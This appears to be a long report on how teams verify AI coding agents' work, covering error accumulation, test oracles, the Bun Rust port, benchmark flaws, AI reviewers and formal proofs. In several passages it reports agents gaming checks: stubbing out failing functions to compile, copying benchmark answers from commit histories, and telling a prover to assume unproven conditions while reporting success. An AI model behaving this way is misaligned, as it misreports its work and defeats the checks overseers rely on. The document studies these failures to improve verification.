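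This reply is convincing about what oversight could be, but it concedes much of Passi and Singh's case against how oversight often works now. Someone also has to think of the fruit-fly shortcut before writing a test for it. Passi and Singh also want a few deliberate points of friction, and they hold the companies that build and deploy agents responsible as well as users. A developer with a clear plan, good tests and an hour to spare can supervise one agent well, but probably can't supervise five on a deadline, even with another approval button.

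### What happens to documents over a long run

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much damage accumulates when nobody checks a model's work between steps. They gave models pairs of instructions, the second of which reversed the first, and ran each instruction in a separate session. For example, a model splits a set of accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original contents, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every task.

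The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and Python programming. Programs written for each field compare meaning instead of exact wording, so 200 g of butter and 0.2 kg count as the same. The main experiment put each of 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The last column of the table shows what would have remained if every round trip had done the same proportional damage as the first.

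| Average score (%) | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20 at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |

These three models, the best in the test, lost about 25% of the content on average, while the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code made their results about six percentage points worse. The main exception was Python, where 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of the content. Newer models may well do better, since OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% with GPT 4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

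A few round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini's runs and 55% of GPT 5.4's had had at least one such drop.

The three researchers work at Microsoft, which later clarified in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* that the measure of corruption does not cover whether the model completed its task or whether the user was satisfied. The study's tools were also simpler than those in commercial products, which can check and repair work between steps. Microsoft puts the loss at 19–34% for strong models, matching the range for the five best in the study, and at less than 1% on average for Python.

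The Python result is the most relevant to coding agents and the most reassuring. However, it is easier to define a correct restoration of a Python file than a correct change to one. Software projects also contain documentation, settings and data, so an agent could keep the code intact and still damage a price list that the code reads.

### How small errors accumulate

Suppose each step of a run has a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing n steps without an error is 0.99^n, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 61% for 50. The same formula gives the share of a document that survives n steps if each one preserves 99% of what is left.

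The assumption that nobody corrects the errors is often false for coding agents, because they run tests and fix what fails. Human checks help in the same way. Suppose someone checks a 50-step run after every 10 steps, and each check has an 80% chance of finding and repairing whatever went wrong since the last one. The chance of finishing without an uncorrected error rises from 61% to about 91%.

Errors are often not independent either. An agent that misunderstands what a reset token is may get every later step wrong, so its accuracy after the first mistake could be much lower than 99%. But if many mistakes share one cause, they cluster in a few runs, and more runs finish without errors than the formula predicts.

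The error rate can also change during a run or differ between tasks. In Laban and colleagues' main experiment, all three leading models preserved more content than their initial rate of loss implied. GPT 5.4 still scored nearly 59% after 100 edits, whereas its initial rate would have left about 5%. One likely reason is that some documents survived almost untouched, while others were badly damaged early and had less content left to lose.

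An average also doesn't show how the damage is spread. Documents that lose 1% at every step and documents that have a 5% chance of losing 20% at each step both retain about 90% on average after 10 steps. In the first case every document has lost about a tenth, while in the second 60% are undamaged and the rest have lost at least a fifth. The DELEGATE-52 results look more like the second case, so a supervisor who inspects one step and finds nothing wrong has learned little about the rest of the run.

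### How often to check

Checking less often saves the supervisor time but lets the agent build more work on its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes 10 minutes and finds every error, 1% of steps go wrong, and each step from the first error until the next check takes 2 minutes to repair. Checks and repairs together would then take about 206 minutes per 100 steps if the supervisor checked every 5 steps, 61 minutes if they checked every 35, and 84 minutes if they checked only after the hundredth. If 4% of steps went wrong, the best interval would fall from about 35 steps to about 20.

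A team can use this reasoning for work it can repair. It should check before an irreversible action, even if it checked recently. It should also check early when a task is unfamiliar, since a wrong assumption in the plan can affect everything that follows.

OpenAI's figures suggest that long tasks still need attention during the run. In the six months before its September 2026 report, over half of its researchers' successful tasks that would take a person an estimated 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Some interventions may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks.

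This limits how many long tasks one person can supervise. If half of such tasks need an intervention, independently of one another, and a developer starts four at once, the chance that all four finish without help is about 6%.

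## Checking the result with tests and AI reviewers

Once an agent returns its work, a team usually begins with the checks that take the least effort, since there is little point in asking a person to read code that doesn't start. Checks that take more effort can find faults that the easier ones miss, but every check needs a standard for what counts as correct.

### From type checks to mutation testing

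A type check confirms that each operation in the code gets the right kind of data, for example that the program never adds a date to an email address. Static analysis searches the code for known bad patterns without running it. Both take seconds or minutes and cover even the lines that rarely run. But both can miss a mistake that lets a single-use password reset link work twice, because the faulty code can use the right kinds of data and contain no known bad pattern.

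A typical test suite consists of example tests, each of which tries one chosen input. For example, a test might request a link, set a password, open the link again and expect the expired page. It shows how the program behaves only in that case, which someone has to think of first.

In property-based testing, a developer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to look for an exception. One rule for the reset page is that customers can always log in with the password they have just set. The tool might try a password that ends in a space, a case few people would think to test by hand. The login would fail if the reset page removes the space and the login page doesn't.

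If another program already does the same job, a team can use it as a reference. A company that rewrites its invoice calculation could run the old and new code on last year's 100,000 orders and investigate every difference. If 12 totals differ by a cent, the new code may be rounding discounts at a different step. The team doesn't have to work out the correct totals itself, but the comparison won't reveal errors the two programs share.

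Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or damaged inputs and records any crashes. Coverage-guided fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alter them further. A fuzzer might delete characters from a reset link until the token is empty and the page crashes. But if the page instead matched the empty token to the empty token field of a customer who never asked for a reset, an attacker could take over that account. The fuzzer would report nothing because the page didn't crash.

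In mutation testing, which Schmalbach used in his pilot study, a tool makes small damaging changes to the program and runs the tests after each one. If it deletes the line that marks a reset link as used and every test still passes, none of the tests checks that links work only once. Running a two-minute test suite after each of 500 changes takes nearly 17 hours on one machine. Mutation testing also can't detect that a rule was never implemented, as with the original reusable link, because there is no line for the tool to delete.

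Apart from type checks and some static analysis, all these methods try particular inputs. Showing that a program behaves correctly on every possible input takes a proof.

### The test oracle problem

A test's oracle is whatever determines the right output, such as a reference program or an expected value that someone typed in. A fuzzer's oracle is the rule that programs shouldn't crash, which takes no work to specify but detects only one kind of failure. Most new features have no reference program, so a person or a model has to work out the expected results. This can be as hard as writing the feature, a difficulty software engineers call the oracle problem.

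The author of a test can build their own misunderstandings into it, as the developer with the reusable reset link suspected. Suppose an assignment says that reset links expire after an hour, meaning an hour after the company sends the email. The agent takes it to mean an hour after the customer first opens the link. Its test opens a link, moves the clock forward 61 minutes and checks for the expired page. The test passes, but a link left unopened in an old email will still work years later.

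A human programmer who misread the sentence would write the same code and the same test. More tests don't help if they all follow from the same misreading. Mutation testing doesn't help either, because these tests do check what the code does.

The expected results should therefore come from a source other than the code's author, such as acceptance criteria written beforehand, a published standard, or a colleague who has read only the requirements. A second agent that hasn't seen the code is a cheaper option. It can't copy the first agent's mistakes from the code, but it may misread the requirements in the same way.

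A good oracle is useless if the check never ran or ran on an old version of the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) treats this as a separate kind of failure from a weak oracle. An agent's closing message can't replace the check. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs across 50 tasks and four models, in which one model submitted work every time but an external oracle accepted only 44% of it.

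### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and memory-management mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026 one of the developers, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that porting Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust took 11 days. He supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. In a typical workflow, one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

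Sumner began by spending three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried it on 3 of the 1,448 files. Claude then translated the rest. None of the translated code worked at first, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. After Claude fixed these, Sumner had it work on failing tests. He merged the port once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

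The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which was written in TypeScript and so could run unchanged against either version of Bun. On Debian Linux, its 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million comparisons with expected results. Sumner says the port skipped or deleted none of the tests, and he checked by hand that they were really running. The old Zig code provided a second check, because reviewers could compare each translated file with the original.

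The merged change added just over a million lines, about 92,000 per day of the project, so Sumner could not have read it all closely. He read many files next to their originals and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies.

### What the Bun tests missed

The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. The team has fixed them all, and Sumner describes four in detail.

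| What went wrong in translation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rust removes a certain kind of internal check from release builds, and this one contained a step that the program needed | Live reloading broke for some projects, though it worked in debug builds |
| The Zig code ignored a stray final byte in some text, while the Rust code treated it as a fatal error | Reading that text crashed Bun |
| Claude left a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272 | Real projects reached the limit, and Bun crashed |
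| Zig processed colour codes before inserting text into a message, and Rust processed them afterwards | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

All four had passed the whole test suite, so the suite evidently didn't cover those situations. Comparing the two versions side by side also offered little protection, because most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In the file-name case, Claude had also copied an old mistake from the Zig code. That mistake had been harmless until the lower limit made it reachable.

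The tests also couldn't establish that the new code handled memory safely. Rust's guarantees rely on programmers getting the code right inside sections marked "unsafe", and Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such sections a week after the merge. The audit, which AI carried out, also found faulty functions wrongly labelled safe. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026), a blogger's summary, describes a public report of one such function, filed within two days of the merge.

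After the merge, the team started fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and code. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. The team also completed 11 rounds of AI security review.

The port still seems to have gone well. It fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, and Claude Code has run on it since June. The software company Prisma tested the port under its own production conditions and found it better behaved than the previous stable release, but warned that the unsafe code still needed auditing. Nineteen regressions in about 780,000 lines is roughly one for every 41,000 lines. That is very few, but it includes only the faults found by July, before the release of Bun 1.4, the first official version in Rust.

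### Why a port is easier to verify than a new product

A port should do what the old program did, so developers can settle most questions that the assignment leaves open by checking the old program. A developer who wonders how Bun should treat a stray byte, for example, can run the Zig version and see. The password-reset page had no earlier version, so someone had to decide whether a link should work twice. In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, a port has a small requirement gap if users were content with the old behaviour.

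This makes Bun a poor guide to how quickly agents can build and verify something new. Even for other ports, *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists demanding conditions: an engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely robust test suite, and the money for a great deal of computing. Bun's port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. A company whose tests cover only the main features would have to write many more before it could trust a translation.

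Old behaviour is also the wrong standard wherever the new program should differ. One of Bun's tests gave it data nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The Rust version failed the test because it used less memory per level than the original and could read the data.

### Tests that reject correct work

The best evidence on faulty tests comes from benchmarks, because researchers have audited them closely. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of a real issue and the code from before the fix. Tests that the agent can't see, mostly from the original programmers' fix, then determine whether its solution counts as correct.

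OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that fixed three faults.

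OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be common, and didn't audit the other 362. The roughly 82 flawed problems it found make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Its explanation also applies to ordinary companies. Programmers usually write tests to check one specific change, with their own solution in front of them, and such tests can be a poor definition of what any correct solution must do. When an agent's work fails a test, someone should check whether the assignment included the requirement being tested. Otherwise the agent may spoil a good solution to make the test pass.

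### Tests that pass inadequate work

Even when code passes the tests, the maintainers who decide which changes enter a project may reject it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each one.

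Maintainers don't judge consistently, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests.

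Some rejections were for code quality, such as long-winded code or a disregard for the project's conventions. Others were for changes that broke something else or failed to solve the original problem, faults that better tests could have caught.

METR's study is better evidence about what a passed test proves than about what current agents can do, and METR doesn't claim that agents can't produce acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers normally revise their work after review. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. Better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems, and models released since late 2025 may do better.

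METR also showed maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one problem. Differences in sampling may explain why this seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR looked at failures by models of varying strength, many of which had probably just got the answer wrong, while OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model kept failing. Most failed tests probably point to real faults, but a test that a good agent fails repeatedly may itself be faulty.

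### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent that has to make a check pass may do so in a way that defeats the check's purpose. When Sumner told Claude to get the Rust code to compile, it began swapping functions that had errors for empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

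Models have also found answers to benchmark problems instead of working them out. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In OpenAI's first audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors thought almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description didn't, which it apparently remembered from the software's release notes. Remembering an answer is different from cheating, but both make the score overstate what the model can do on a new problem.

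The best models now pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing some of the broken ones. Some incomplete solutions will pass because the tests cover too little of the requested feature.

None of this shows how often agents game tests in everyday work, where they are less likely to come across the answer. A team can still guard against it with little effort by keeping a few acceptance tests where the agent can't read them, and by running the final check on a clean copy of the code instead of relying on the agent's own run. But the agent can't use hidden tests to find and fix its mistakes.

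### How AI reviewers work

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and reports possible faults. One reviews most pull requests at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's reviewer. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, they describe it as one of several safeguards, to be used alongside monitoring of the agent's reasoning and actions.

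The simplest AI reviewer is a model prompted to find problems in the diff. A more capable one can also search the rest of the repository and run code to check whether another part of the program relied on something the change removed. In a talk about OpenAI's system, Trębacz (2025) reported that reviewers with access to the whole repository did much better than those with only the diff. Anthropic's reviewer uses several agents on each change.

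Sumner, by contrast, gave his reviewers only the diff and told them to assume that the code was wrong. He didn't want them to be persuaded by the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. The two approaches are compatible, since a reviewer can have the whole repository without seeing that reasoning.

One of Sumner's reviewers caught a bug in code that had compiled and looked plausible. The program had another component close a connection, but released memory that the component still needed before it had finished. The component would then have released the same memory a second time. This kind of crash can depend on timing, so an ordinary test might well have missed it.

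### How many faults they catch

A reviewer's accuracy has two measures. Precision is the share of its comments that identify real problems, and the catch rate is the share of real problems it identifies. If code has 20 defects and a reviewer makes 10 comments, 8 of which each identify a different defect, the reviewer's precision is 80% and its catch rate is 40%.

An AI reviewer that catches more real bugs often raises more false alarms too. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that OpenAI could adjust how aggressively an early code critic, trained in 2024, looked for problems. A more aggressive search found more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that for its current reviewer, OpenAI chose to favour precision, meaning fewer false alarms, so that developers would keep trusting it.

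The AI companies publish figures that say something about precision and very little about catch rates:

- At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, according to ZenML. They may have ignored some good comments and followed some bad ones.
- Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, as InfoQ (2026) reports. This probably overstates precision, since a busy engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.
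- The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. On changes of more than 1,000 lines, InfoQ adds, the reviewer found something 84% of the time, and 7.5 issues on average.

The last set of figures shows how often the reviewer comments, but not how many faults it misses. Calculating a catch rate requires a list of all the faults in the code. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes one attempt at a substitute, in which a model lists the suggestions that people and the review bot made on each change and checks which ones the final code reflects. This allows a comparison between the bot and human reviewers, but it leaves out any fault that neither mentioned.

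In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) tested AI review against a list of only eight problems, which a quality-assurance engineer had recorded in five files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully identified two of them when given a detailed review procedure and none when given a brief prompt. In a repeat with three runs of each, the gap shrank to 6 of 24 against 5 of 24. A further test of 184 runs found that a stronger model made more difference than the detailed procedure.

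The study's catch rate of about 25% can't be generalized, because the engineer was not an expert programmer and three of the eight problems concerned the presentation of a document. Claude also reported nearly 50 other problems in each condition, some of which may have been more serious than the eight.

Anthropic's AI review also costs $15 to $25 per change on average, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs*. At $20 per change, the team that merges 40 changes a week would pay about $800 a week. That is cheap compared with an engineer's time, so the team might want to run two or three reviewers on every change.

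### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A second reviewer helps only if it catches defects that the first one misses. Suppose 20% of changes are defective and each of two AI reviewers catches 70% of the defective ones. With a single reviewer, the defective changes that get through make up 0.20 × 0.30, or 6%, of all changes. With two reviewers whose errors are independent, that falls to 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.30, or 1.8%. If both always miss the same defects, it stays at 6%.

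Adding a reviewer can also add false alarms. The last column of the table assumes that each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of good changes.

| Share of all changes (illustrative) | Missed defects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Two with independent errors | 1.8% | 15.2% |
| Two with identical errors | 6.0% | 8.0% |

The independent reviewer catches defects in another 4.2% of changes and raises false alarms on another 7.2%, which someone has to investigate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed defect does. In the earlier example, where a missed defect did harm equal to 200 hours of work, delegating was better than working by hand only if the check caught more than about 84% of defective work. Two independent reviewers catch 91%, while two identical ones still catch 70%. To reach 84%, the second reviewer must catch nearly half of the defects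 that the first one misses.

AI reviewers are likely to share errors with each other and with the agent that wrote the code. OpenAI uses the same model to write and review code, as did Sumner. Kwon argues that a model reviewing its own work will repeat the reasoning mistake that caused a defect, but he did not measure this. In his first experiment, Claude missed the same three document faults with both prompts, which is consistent with a shared blind spot, though three faults is a very small sample.

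The Bun port is a larger but less tidy example. Two copies of Claude reviewed every line, but the 19 regressions still got through. Sumner doesn't report how many defects one copy caught and the other missed, so we can't calculate how much their errors overlapped. The reviewers did catch many faults made by the copy that wrote the code, so a fresh session with hostile instructions clearly helps, even with the same model.

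OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro hints that AI reviewers are more likely than people to miss gaps in tests. Among the tasks that an automated filter had flagged, engineers identified tests that covered too little in tasks making up 9.4% of the whole benchmark, while the AI-led review identified them in 4.1%. Missing these gaps is a problem because changes with incomplete tests are the kind that get past automated checks.

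Agreement between AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a change is correct. Two reviewers that approve everything will always agree. Jarmak gives an example in which two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail 5 and disagree about 10. They agree 90% of the time, but each passes 90 items, so they would agree 82% of the time even if they passed items at random at that rate.

A team can make shared errors less likely by using a model from another company as the second reviewer, or by spending the money on a different kind of check, such as fuzzing. To test whether this worked, it can collect 20 faults that once reached its customers, put each back into a copy of the code, and record which reviewers find it. The team should leave out any faults whose fixes the models could look up in the repository's history. Suppose two reviewers each find 14 of the 20. If both miss the same 6,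 the second reviewer has added nothing. If only about 2 faults get past both, the reviewers' errors are close to independent. Twenty faults give only a rough answer.

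## Proving that a program meets its specification

A test suite can pass because nobody thought of the input that would make the program fail. Formal verification covers every permitted input. Someone writes the specification as a mathematical statement, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program satisfies it. A checker, which can be a fairly small program, then checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. A valid proof rules out every violation of the specification, but the program can still have faults that the specification allows.

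### Specifying a sorting program

Suppose a company wants a function that sorts a list of prices from lowest to highest. An obvious specification is that no price in the output is higher than the one after it. But a function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. An agent could write a valid proof that this function meets the specification, and the checker would correctly accept it.

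The specification must also require the output to contain the same prices as the input, including repeats. Otherwise a function could turn 5, 3, 5 into 3, 5. The full version has two conditions:

output[i] ≤ output[j] whenever i < j

count(v, output) = count(v, input) for every value v

Here count(v, list) is the number of times v appears in the list.

Suppose the program takes the prices one at a time and inserts each into its proper place in the output. The proof uses a loop invariant, a fact that stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that the output is in order and contains exactly the prices taken so far. This is true at the start, when the output is empty, and each correct insertion keeps it true. When no prices are left, the invariant amounts to the two conditions above. The argument works for a list of any length. If the program skipped any price already in the output,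 the output would be missing a price after the first repeat, and no valid proof could exist.

Neither condition limits how long the program can take. A program could meet both by trying every possible order until it found a sorted one, which for 20 prices might take more than two quintillion attempts. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports five milder cases, in which a coding agent replaced a hard-to-verify algorithm with a simpler one that was correct but less efficient.

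### Why an untrusted model can write the proof

The checker applies the same rules of logic whoever wrote the proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

A proof can be too long for anyone to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof, which he found with Claude, was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that, a day after the announcement, the organisation behind Lean had run the proof through its checker and had "full confidence" in it.

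Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the core of a proof checker, called the kernel, should be only a few thousand lines long so that people can audit all of it. Programmers have also written independent versions of Lean's kernel, and any disagreement between them exposes a bug (Lean, 2026).

In Dafny, another programming language, and Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the program's author adds hints such as loop invariants, and an automatic solver does much of the remaining reasoning (*AlgoVeri*, 2026). This saves writing, but the team has to trust a solver that is far larger than a kernel.

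An agent can get past a proof checker by changing the statement it has to prove or adding a convenient assumption. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes an agent that couldn't prove some required conditions, told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began excluding sections of code from the proof. Ye and colleagues guard against such tricks by moving only the agent's work into a fresh copy of the project and rejecting any unapproved assumption.

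Assumptions can also bring in faulty software. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean had accepted (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). When a program tried to read one byte from far beyond the end of a piece of text, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used this mismatch to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The proof used an option that trusts compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists that trust as an extra assumption, so a team can catch this kind of proof by having Lean print its assumptions.

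### The case for proving more software

Formal verification is expensive, so few companies have used it. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which had 8,700 lines of code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work for each line of code. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than a proof would, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

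He expects AI to change this by writing the proofs. If an agent can prove that its code meets the specification, he sees no need for people to read the code, just as they don't read the machine instructions a compiler produces. This would directly address the verification gap. A team that can properly review 25 of its 40 weekly changes might manage all 40 if it only had to read the specifications.

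The shorter the specification is compared with the code, the more reading this saves. The sorting specification is two lines long, however complicated the algorithm is. But in *VeriContest* (2026), Xie, Pawagi and colleagues' collection of 1,006 programming-contest problems, the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33. Reviewers would save little reading there, and most programmers find formal logic harder to read than code.

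De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. An agent writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. People then have to read only the slow program, which is written in ordinary code. He also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true only if someone other than the agent controls the statement being proved and the assumptions the proof may use.

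### How well models write proofs and specifications

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure different parts of the work. *VeriContest* uses Verus and mostly gives models one attempt. *Vero* gives coding agents 90 minutes and the Lean tools to work on 43 projects based on real repositories, with 2,705 human-reviewed specifications. *Vero* counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification. The table shows only the results for GPT-5.5, which performed best in the main comparisons.

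| Task | What the model receives | Number of tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a specification (Verus) | Description in English | 1,006 | 57.2% |
| Write a proof (Verus) | Specification and code | 1,006 | 13.8% |
| Write a proof, with up to ten rounds of repair (Verus) | Specification and code | 200 | 48.5% |
| Write specification, code and proof (Verus) | Description in English | 1,006 | 6.8% |
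| Write all proofs (Lean) | Specifications and code | 43 projects | 25 projects |
| Write all code and proofs (Lean) | Specifications | 43 projects | 27 projects |

The checker's error messages helped much more than extra attempts alone. On the 200-problem subset, success rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten, while ten separate attempts without error messages reached only 20.5%. One-attempt scores therefore understate what a coding agent can do.

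In *Vero*, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. Many of the unproved specifications needed the same invariants, facts about the whole project that the agent never found. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 8 projects when it wrote both the code and the proofs, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

The same model wrote correct code for 97.5% of the *VeriContest* problems but correct specifications for only 57.2%. This is a serious weakness if people don't write the specification, because a faulty specification can make a wrong program look proven correct.

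Translation avoids much of this difficulty, as it did for Bun, because the original defines what is correct. Theorem, a company that develops verification tools, reports in *lf-lean* that it automatically generated specifications for translating 1,276 formal statements from a textbook into Lean. Models completed 97% of the translations on their own, and the company's staff spent about two days on the hardest six. The company estimates that the whole task would have taken people more than two and a half years.

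### Accepted proofs that prove very little

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an earlier research system in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 simple programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about what the result should be, so Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Only 1.9% had a proof tied to a separately defined requirement. The missing statements don't mean the programs were wrong, and the example in the system's prompt lacked one too. But a high acceptance rate means little unless people know what the proofs establish.

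A proof can also refer to a requirement that looks right but is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose requirement, "MaxCorrect", is only that the result be at least zero. A function that always returns 0 meets it. Their system accepts only proofs that refer to a separate specification, yet 14.8% of its accepted programs failed hidden tests on 687 *VeriContest* problems. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although the tests alone can't establish that.

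Experts make the same kind of mistake. After reviewers had approved the *VeriContest* specifications, Xie and colleagues tested them on deliberately wrong answers. Sixty specifications, about 6% of the total, accepted some of these answers. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a list, and its specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions. A team can test its own specifications this way before attempting a proof. For the sorting program, the first wrong answer to try is an empty list.

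### Security software that agents wrote and proved

Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, supervised agents that wrote encryption routines, internet security protocols and a secure-messaging client in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for proof. Agents wrote all but 1,800 of the roughly 77,700 lines of code. The prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, such as that a program never reads past the end of an array.

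Work on two encryption schemes and a prototype of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI charges. Philipp spent about six hours on one of the schemes, FrodoKEM, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work. He estimates that using AI was 20 to 40 times faster, but calls this single comparison illustrative. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for under $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months.

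The proofs in Philipp's collection vary in what they show. For a few encryption routines, they show that the code computes the right function. For all the protocols and the newer quantum-resistant encryption schemes, they mostly show only that the code won't fail with errors such as an overflow, so it could still compute the wrong answer.

To make an encryption key, the SSH prototype had to join four pieces of data in a fixed order and hash the result, but the agent swapped two of the pieces. The prover still confirmed every condition. The initial connection worked, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tried the program with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Testing two copies of his own program against each other would presumably have missed the error, because both would have made the same mistake.

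The agent's code packed the data correctly only for the smallest of FrodoKEM's several sizes, and published test values for the larger sizes exposed the fault. Philipp concludes that the human's main job is to check the specification against the standard, and he recommends that standards bodies publish their specifications in a form that provers can use.

### A compression library with a bug underneath

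De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. AI agents wrote lean-zip and its proofs with little human guidance. Its central theorem is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged, but lean-zip passed zlib's existing tests as well.

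A blogger then removed the theorems from the library, so that Claude wouldn't know anyone had verified it, and had Claude attack it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that about 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory faults in the library's own code, but did find a serious one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. A 156-byte ZIP file could make the runtime reserve a tiny amount of memory and then try to write a huge amount of data into it.

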